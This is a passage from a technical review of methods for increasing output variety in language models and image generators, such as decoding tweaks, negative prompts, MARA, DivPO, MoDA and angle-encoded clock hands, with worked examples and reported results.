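Suppressing single tokens can also affect harmless words, because a word may consist of several tokens that appear in other words. For a stock phrase, the software can instead wait until the whole phrase has appeared, return to its first token, lower that token's probability and let the model continue from there. This takes extra time because some of the generated text is discarded. It also requires a list of exact phrases, so a construction such as "not just X but Y" needs a pattern that matches its many forms.

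Banning a word makes every remaining word more likely, including the unsuitable ones. In the earlier example at temperature 1, banning "river" leaves 20% of the original probability. After rescaling, "thief" becomes the new default with 55%, "weaver" has 20%, and the unsuitable words have 25%, up from 5%. Mozo Quesada and colleagues saw similar effects when they banned favourite names in the prompt. Adding min-p would remove the unsuitable words in this example, but it would not prevent a new default.

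### Getting different pictures from one prompt

Stratified prompting also works for images if the generator follows the added instructions. For example, software could add a random time to every request for a clock. This would remove the 10:10 default from GPT 2.5 Sunburst but not from Flux.2 Max, which drew 10:10 in Cazzaniga's test even when the prompt named another time.

A negative prompt can discourage a default without naming a replacement. It takes the place of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance, so the ideal target becomes

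p(x | c)^w p(x | n)^(1−w)

where c is the prompt, n is the negative prompt and w is the guidance strength. Suppose 70% of the pictures for a prompt are glossy, and the word "glossy" used as a prompt would raise this to 90%. With "glossy" as the negative prompt and w = 3, glossy pictures get a weight of 0.7³ × 0.9⁻² = 0.42 and the others get 0.3³ × 0.1⁻² = 2.7. The glossy share falls from 70% to 14%. If the negative prompt had no effect on gloss, the share would stay at 70%. A negative prompt of "10:10" may therefore achieve little, because captions rarely give the time on a watch. The method adds no computation to ordinary guidance, but a distilled model that runs the network only once per step has no second estimate to replace.

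The simplest way to get different pictures is to start from different noise. Different noise changes the layout more readily than it changes features that the model draws the same way almost every time, such as the hands of a clock. Weaker guidance can increase the effect of the noise, as can Gandikota and Bau's method for distilled models.

Other methods generate a batch of pictures together, measure how similar the unfinished pictures are at each denoising step, and adjust them to be less alike. A simple version aims to multiply the probability of each batch by exp(−λS), where S is the similarity and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose a model makes glossy pictures 80% of the time and matt ones 20% of the time, and S is 1 if two pictures match and 0 if they differ.

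| Strength λ | Two pictures differ in style | Share of matt pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent pictures) | 32% | 20% |
| 1 | 56% | 31% |
| 2 | 78% | 40% |

The result depends on which differences the similarity measure detects. If it responds more to backgrounds than to the hands of a clock, the batch may show clocks set to 10:10 in a kitchen, an office and a forest. Forcing the pictures too far apart can also produce some to which the model rightly assigns a low probability. Comparing the pictures takes extra computation, and separate batches can still resemble one another.

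### Can a prompt recover what training removed?

Karouzos and colleagues concluded that OLMo 3's loss of variety lies in its weights. *PRISM* (2026) cites their study in arguing that post-training data and learned weights can reduce diversity, as can the sampling method. This seems to conflict with the result that a prompt can recover two thirds of a base model's diversity.

The two findings are compatible because the weights determine a separate distribution for every prompt. Training can make a model answer "Write a metaphor about time" with a river almost every time and still leave it able to list a thief, a weaver and a candle when asked for several metaphors. Karouzos and colleagues found that switching off the models' reasoning failed to restore most of the variety, but they did not ask for several answers at once, so their result does not rule out that other prompts could restore it.

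The 66.8% refers to a diversity score, and the share of lost ideas recovered could be different. The trained model's lists could differ from one another in new ways and still omit much of what the base model would have written. Some of the base model's variety is also worthless, so 100% is not necessarily the right goal. Researchers could find out what is still missing by labelling the good ideas in a large set of base-model answers, then checking which ones the trained model never produces under any of several prompts.

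### Variety and specific requests

None of these diversity methods guarantees that a model will follow a particular unusual request. A model that set every clock to a random minute would have no default time, but it would show 2:35 in only about one of every 720 pictures. It would need about 2,160 attempts for a 95% chance of showing that time at least once. GPT 2.5 Sunburst can show 2:35 on the first attempt because it interprets the instruction correctly, not because its pictures are more varied.

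Variety helps with a specific request only if the model sometimes gets it right and a person or program can recognise the right answer. If a model follows an instruction 20% of the time, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one success, but they take ten times as much computation as one attempt. Software can easily check whether a text avoids a banned word, while checking a picture may require another model or a person. If the model almost never succeeds, it needs a better form of instruction, such as the drawing of the dials that helped many generators set the clocks correctly.

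## Retraining models to keep or regain variety

Developers can retrain an image generator that almost never draws the requested time on a clock, or a language model that keeps returning to the same few ideas. Some methods change the examples the model learns from, others change the objective that training maximises, and one changes the form of the request given to the model. The image studies mostly aim for steerability, such as the ability to draw an empty shelf on request, while the text studies mostly aim for variety when the prompt leaves the choice open.

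### Synthetic pictures of empty objects

Photographs of kitchen shelves usually show them full, and captions rarely mention what is missing. Chen, Chakka and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems*, tried to supply the missing examples with synthetic pictures. GPT-4o mini listed about 3,000 common objects and wrote prompts such as "an empty table". Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew several pictures for each prompt, and GPT-4o mini discarded those that didn't show the object empty. It also reworded the captions, for example to "a table without any bottles on it". The researchers then fine-tuned five open generators on the resulting 7,600 captioned pictures. The table gives the average share of pictures that GPT-4o mini judged correct.

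| Test | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 214 prompts from a public benchmark | 14.2% | 22.4% |
| 200 prompts written for the study | 28.2% | 52.8% |

The gain of 24.6 points on the study's own prompts probably overstates the method's benefit, because half of those prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, and the same model filtered the training pictures and graded the results. The gain of 8.2 points on the public benchmark is a better guide. When a different model did the scoring, results also improved on both tests, by 5.2 and 17.2 points.

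Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on real photographs or video frames whose captions suggested an empty object lowered its score on the researchers' own prompts from 38% to 35% or 36%. Fine-tuning it on the synthetic pictures raised the score to 54%, but only to 42% without the reworded captions, so the rewording accounted for much of the gain.

The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 100 objects that were not in the training data. Its score rose from 13% to 20% after training, less than half the gain on the main test. On prompts for the opposite state, such as "a tumbler full of water", its score was 40% before training and 39% after. A wine glass filled to the brim would need its own fine-tuning, like that in the post Cazzaniga cites.

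### Keeping the base model's choice of subject

For text, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tried to stop supervised fine-tuning from narrowing a model in the first place. They separate what an answer is about, z, from how the model writes it:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

Suppose a base model sets 5% of its stories by the sea, but 60% of the stories in the fine-tuning data take place there. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the first factor, the choice of setting, towards 60%. The developer usually wants to change only the second factor, the writing. Annotation-anchored training tries to do this in three steps:

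1. **Pretraining.** Another language model reads each passage of the training text and writes short tags for it, such as the topic, location and people. The new model learns to predict the tags and then the passage.
2. **Fine-tuning.** The example answers get tags too. The model sees the prompt, the tags and the answer, but the training loss ignores errors in the tags. Fine-tuning therefore puts almost no direct pressure on the model's choice of subject.
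3. **Use.** The model writes its own tags for a new prompt and then an answer that fits them. Software can remove the tags before anyone reads the answer.

Springer and colleagues trained models of three sizes this way and compared them with ordinary models trained on the same amount of text. They measured the entropy of eight features of the models' stories, including the main character's name and the location.

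| Parameters | Ordinary base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Annotation-anchored | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The average score on nine knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within 1.4 points of the ordinary model's at every size. A language model judge also rated the stories as more varied at the same level of quality. The published samples are uneven, though. One annotation-anchored story is set in Baghdad, while another drifts from a crime wave to a decline in medicine and makes little sense.

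The method needs the tags in both training and generation. When the 2.5-billion-parameter model generated text without them, its entropy fell to 7.01, close to the ordinary model's. Adding tags only during fine-tuning also gave little benefit, so a developer can't apply the method to an existing model without pretraining it again.

In one experiment, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models on equally large sets of stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. The ordinary models' output was more varied when the stories covered more topics, while the variety of the annotation-anchored models' output depended much less on the training data. This is more direct evidence than the OLMo 3 comparison that fine-tuning on narrow examples makes a model's output narrower.

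### Training on many valid answers

If narrow examples cause the problem, a developer can also supply a wider range of them. Supervised fine-tuning minimises −Σ p(y) log q(y), where p is the distribution of the example answers and q is the model's. Suppose the examples for one prompt are 50% rivers, 30% thieves and 20% weavers. A model with the same proportions has a loss of 1.03, while a model that divides its answers 80%, 15% and 5% has a loss of 1.28, so training pushes the second model towards more variety. With only one example answer per prompt, it does this only if similar prompts have different answers.

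Skobelev and colleagues relied on this property in their survey experiments. Open-ended writing is harder because nobody knows how often a river or a thief should appear. Multi-answer reinforcement learning, a related approach listed in *Forty Shades of Blue*, trains a model to give several different answers in one response. This requires a set of good answers, but not a decision about how often each should appear.

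### Giving good answers equal probability

With the usual reinforcement learning objective, two equally good answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model. MARA, short for Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, changes the rewards so that the ideal ratio becomes one to one. It takes every answer whose reward reaches a threshold and chooses as its anchor, z, the one that the reference model is most likely to give. Every other good answer y then receives the reward

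r(z) + β log [π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)]

Suppose the reference model compares time to a river 80% of the time and to a thief 20% of the time, both metaphors earn a reward of 1, and β is 0.1. The river is the anchor and keeps its reward. The thief's reward becomes 1 + 0.1 × ln 4, or about 1.14. In the ideal solution, this increase multiplies the thief's odds by exp(ln 4), or 4, which offsets the river's 4-to-1 advantage and makes the two metaphors equally likely. Answers below the threshold keep their original reward.

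The adjustment also removes differences in quality above the threshold. If the thief had scored 0.95 and the threshold were 0.9, it would still have received 1.14. The threshold therefore determines how much quality a developer gives up for variety.

When GX-Chen and colleagues used MARA on the task of answering 1 or 2, many runs produced both numbers about equally often instead of settling on one. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chatbot requests with a reward model and tested it on creative questions. RLOO in the table is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

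| Training | Quality, by a separate reward model | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

GX-Chen and colleagues say on their project page that MARA improves diversity with no loss in quality. Quality rose, and the forward version gave more distinct answers, although the standard errors are about 0.25. But semantic diversity fell about as much as with RLOO.

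A likely reason is that MARA equalises the probabilities of individual texts rather than of ideas. If there are ten good river metaphors and one good thief metaphor, giving all eleven the same probability still produces a river metaphor 91% of the time. The paper's drug-design experiment fits this explanation: MARA found 4% to 12% more unique molecules above the quality thresholds, but they did not fall into more structurally distinct groups.

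### Preferring rare good answers

Preference training can favour variety just by changing which pairs of answers the model learns from. *Diverse Preference Optimization*, or DivPO, uses the same loss as DPO. It samples many answers to a prompt, scores them with a reward model and groups the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers separately. It then picks the rarest answer in the high-scoring group as the preferred one and the most common answer in the low-scoring group as the rejected one. Rarity can be measured by an answer's probability under the model, by how unusual its words are or by using another language model as a judge.

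Take four metaphors for time:

| Answer | Reward | How common |
|---|---|---|
| A well-phrased river | 0.90 | Common |
| A candle | 0.85 | Rare |
| A clumsy river | 0.25 | Common |
| Nonsense | 0.20 | Rare |

Ordinary DPO would pair the good river with the nonsense, which would make rivers more likely. If DivPO counts scores in the top 20% of the score range as good and those in the bottom 20% as bad, it would pair the candle with the clumsy river. Both pairs teach the model to prefer a good answer to a bad one, but only the second weakens the default.

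*Diverse Preference Optimization* first tests the method on a request for a random character with a name, birthplace and job. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct named more than 10% of its characters Astrid. After training, the share of unique names, cities and jobs was up to 30% higher than in the original model. It was up to 45.6% higher than after ordinary DPO, and quality was also better. For stories, the paper reports a 74.6% increase in diversity with win rates similar to those of standard methods. The character test used the same single prompt for training and evaluation, so it shows that training can make answers to a known request more varied, but not that the variety carries over to new requests.

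### Numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* introduces MoDA, a method that controls variety by adding a line such as "You are role 3" to the instructions. During training, six numbered roles answer the same prompt, and each answer earns a reward for how much it differs from the most similar of the other five. An answer earns this reward only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to that prompt, so that gibberish isn't rewarded just for being different. The training also penalises excessive length and switching languages.

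When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades before MoDA training and 40 afterwards. Across four sets of open-ended tasks, the MoDA model's semantic diversity was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for a model trained with DivPO. Its average score on seven general tests was 7.0 points higher than the DivPO model's and 10.3 points higher than the original model's. The diversity scores may overstate MoDA's advantage, because its training rewarded the same kind of embedding distance that they measure. The count of blue shades does not have this problem, but it covers only one question.

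### Setting a target for how often each view appears

A developer may have a particular mix in mind rather than as much variety as possible. Dierking and colleagues propose adding a second penalty to the usual objective:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is how often the model expresses each perspective and q is the developer's target. In the ideal solution, the share of each perspective is proportional to p_R^(1−α) q^α, where p_R is its share after ordinary RLHF and α = λ / (β + λ). Suppose RLHF would produce 99% river metaphors and 1% thief metaphors, and the target is 50% of each. The river share falls to 91% when λ equals β, and to 61% when λ is nine times β. The relative probabilities of the different river metaphors do not change, so those metaphors stay as similar to one another as before.

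The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses a language model to place each answer on a seven-point scale between two opposing values. It tracks how often each position has appeared in recent answers and adds λ × log(target share / recent share) to each answer's reward. If a position should appear 25% of the time but has recently appeared 5% of the time, an answer that takes it gets a bonus of about 1.6 at λ = 1.

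Dierking and colleagues tested this in two runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In each run, they rewarded one side of one cultural value and set a target mix for another value.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the rewarded side | 43% → 97% | 82% → 91% |
| KL divergence from the target mix | 0.58 → 0.24 | 1.12 → 0.67 |

Both runs moved the mix towards the target while making the rewarded value more dominant. In the second run, the improvement came mostly from fewer neutral answers, and the two goals partly conflicted. The remaining gap is larger than the theory suggests. With the settings used (β = 0.01 and λ = 1), the formula would turn a 99-to-1 split into roughly 51 to 49. Training may have stopped well short of the ideal solution, which assumes that the model's probabilities can be set freely for every prompt.

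The tally also pools answers to different questions, so a model could meet a target of half rivers and half fires by always using a river for time and a fire for love. Dierking and colleagues consider this reasonable for values, since users rarely need the same question answered from several sides, but it would not help someone who asks for ten metaphors about time. The rewards in these runs also concerned values rather than writing quality, so the effect on quality is unknown.

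### Giving a clock's hands as angles

Güzelant and colleagues modified Stable Diffusion 2.1 to receive the angle of each clock hand instead of the text "2:35". They encode an angle θ as the pair (sin θ, cos θ) because 359° and 1° are far apart as numbers but almost the same direction. For 2:35, the hour hand at 77.5° becomes (0.98, 0.22) and the minute hand at 210° becomes (−0.50, −0.87).

A small network turns these numbers into two artificial tokens, one for each hand, and inserts them into the prompt. To teach the model where each token belongs, the software limits the area a token can affect during training. In 55% of the examples, this is the region around the token's own hand, in 30% it is the whole clock, and in 15% there is no limit. The model therefore learns to find the hands without help. A second round of training penalises it for giving the right angles to the wrong hands.

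Removing parts of the method shows how much each contributes. These figures give the share of pictures in which both clock hands were within 6° of their requested positions, as read by GPT-5.6.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71.8% |
| No penalty for swapped hands | 66.8% |
| Angles sorted into fixed bins | 42.9% |
| No gradual removal of the region limits | 20.3% |
| No region limits at all | 9.4% |
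| Angles as plain numbers | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuned with the time in ordinary text | 0.7% |

The last row shows that balanced training pictures were not enough here. The clock pictures covered 712 of the 720 possible times, and 10:10 was rarer than average, yet fine-tuning on text prompts barely improved on the original model's 0.4%. A larger text-based training run might do better, since this one adjusted only a small set of added weights and left the text encoder unchanged.

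The full method's accuracy was 63% when judged by Claude Opus 5, 78% when judged by a specialised clock reader, and 75% when judged by people on a sample of 100 pictures. Accuracy also depends on chance during training. Across three runs with different random seeds, the average accuracy measured by the specialised reader was 72%, with a standard deviation of almost 11 points, partly because some runs swapped the clock hands more often.

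Güzelant and colleagues also counted how often untreated generators drew 10:10 when the prompts asked for a range of times. Among the clocks that were readable, the shares were:

| Generator | Pictures | Hands at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1,000 | 33.7% |
| Flux.1 | 1,000 | 26.2% |
| Flux.2 | 1,000 | 48.0% |
| Gemini Nano Banana | 100 | 47.0% |

10:10 was the most common time for all four, but more than half of the readable clocks showed something else.

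The same encoding works for fractions of round objects, such as two fifths of a pie. Without this training, four generators came within 0.10 of the requested fraction in about 20% of pictures, roughly what random fractions would achieve, and the drawn fraction had practically no correlation with the requested one. After training on 10,000 pictures, accuracy was 89.5%. But angles of 0° and 360° have the same sine and cosine, so with the new format a request for a whole pizza can produce a thin slice.

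### One convention at a time or all at once

Training a model to avoid a single convention gives the clearest gains, because anyone can check whether a clock shows 2:35. But each convention needs its own data, and even the clock and fraction models, which share a design, needed separate training. The general methods for text don't require a list of conventions, but their gains are harder to interpret, as the MARA results show.

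How well training carries over to new objects depends on what the objects have in common. The fraction model scored 88.8% on 14 kinds of object it wasn't trained on, almost the same as on trained objects. For empty objects, the gain was much smaller on new objects than on trained ones, possibly because two fifths of a waffle has the same geometry as two fifths of a pie, while an empty drawer looks nothing like an empty park. Among the text methods, MoDA raised semantic diversity by 265% on requests held back from training. Stance-distribution matching protects only the values the developer sets targets for, and the rewarded value still collapsed.

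Nobody has shown that these remedies work on the largest language models. The experiments used models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the problem may be worse in larger ones. Springer and colleagues measured the variety of stories from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 72 billion parameters. The larger base models wrote more varied stories, but the larger instruction-tuned models mostly wrote less varied ones. Annotation-anchored training avoided the most loss of variety at the largest size tested, which is encouraging, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

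None of the experiments retrained a complete commercial product. To use the angle tokens, a product would need software that finds the time in the user's prompt and converts it into those tokens. GPT 2.5 Sunburst and Seedream 5 Pro can already draw requested times written in ordinary digits, so the tokens would mainly help open generators that can't.

### Keeping a narrow default that users can override

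More variety is not always better. Someone who asks for Albert Einstein's birthday wants one answer, and a shop that asks for a picture of a watch may be happy with one set to 10:10. Dierking and colleagues regard a narrow default as a useful fallback when the model has no information about the user. A predictable default also makes a product easier to test.

After their recognition training, a model can keep such a default and still follow unusual requests, although one of the twelve copies then chose the trained side on only 35% of questions. On the political survey questions, recognition training raised steerability to 66%, well above its level before any training, while the default fell only from 93% to 90%.

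MoDA is meant to keep the model's default answer when there is no role number, so a product could add the numbers only when a user asks for several ideas. An image product could similarly load the extra weights for the angle tokens only when the prompt names a time. Every other request for a watch would then go to the original model, which would still show the usual 10:10.
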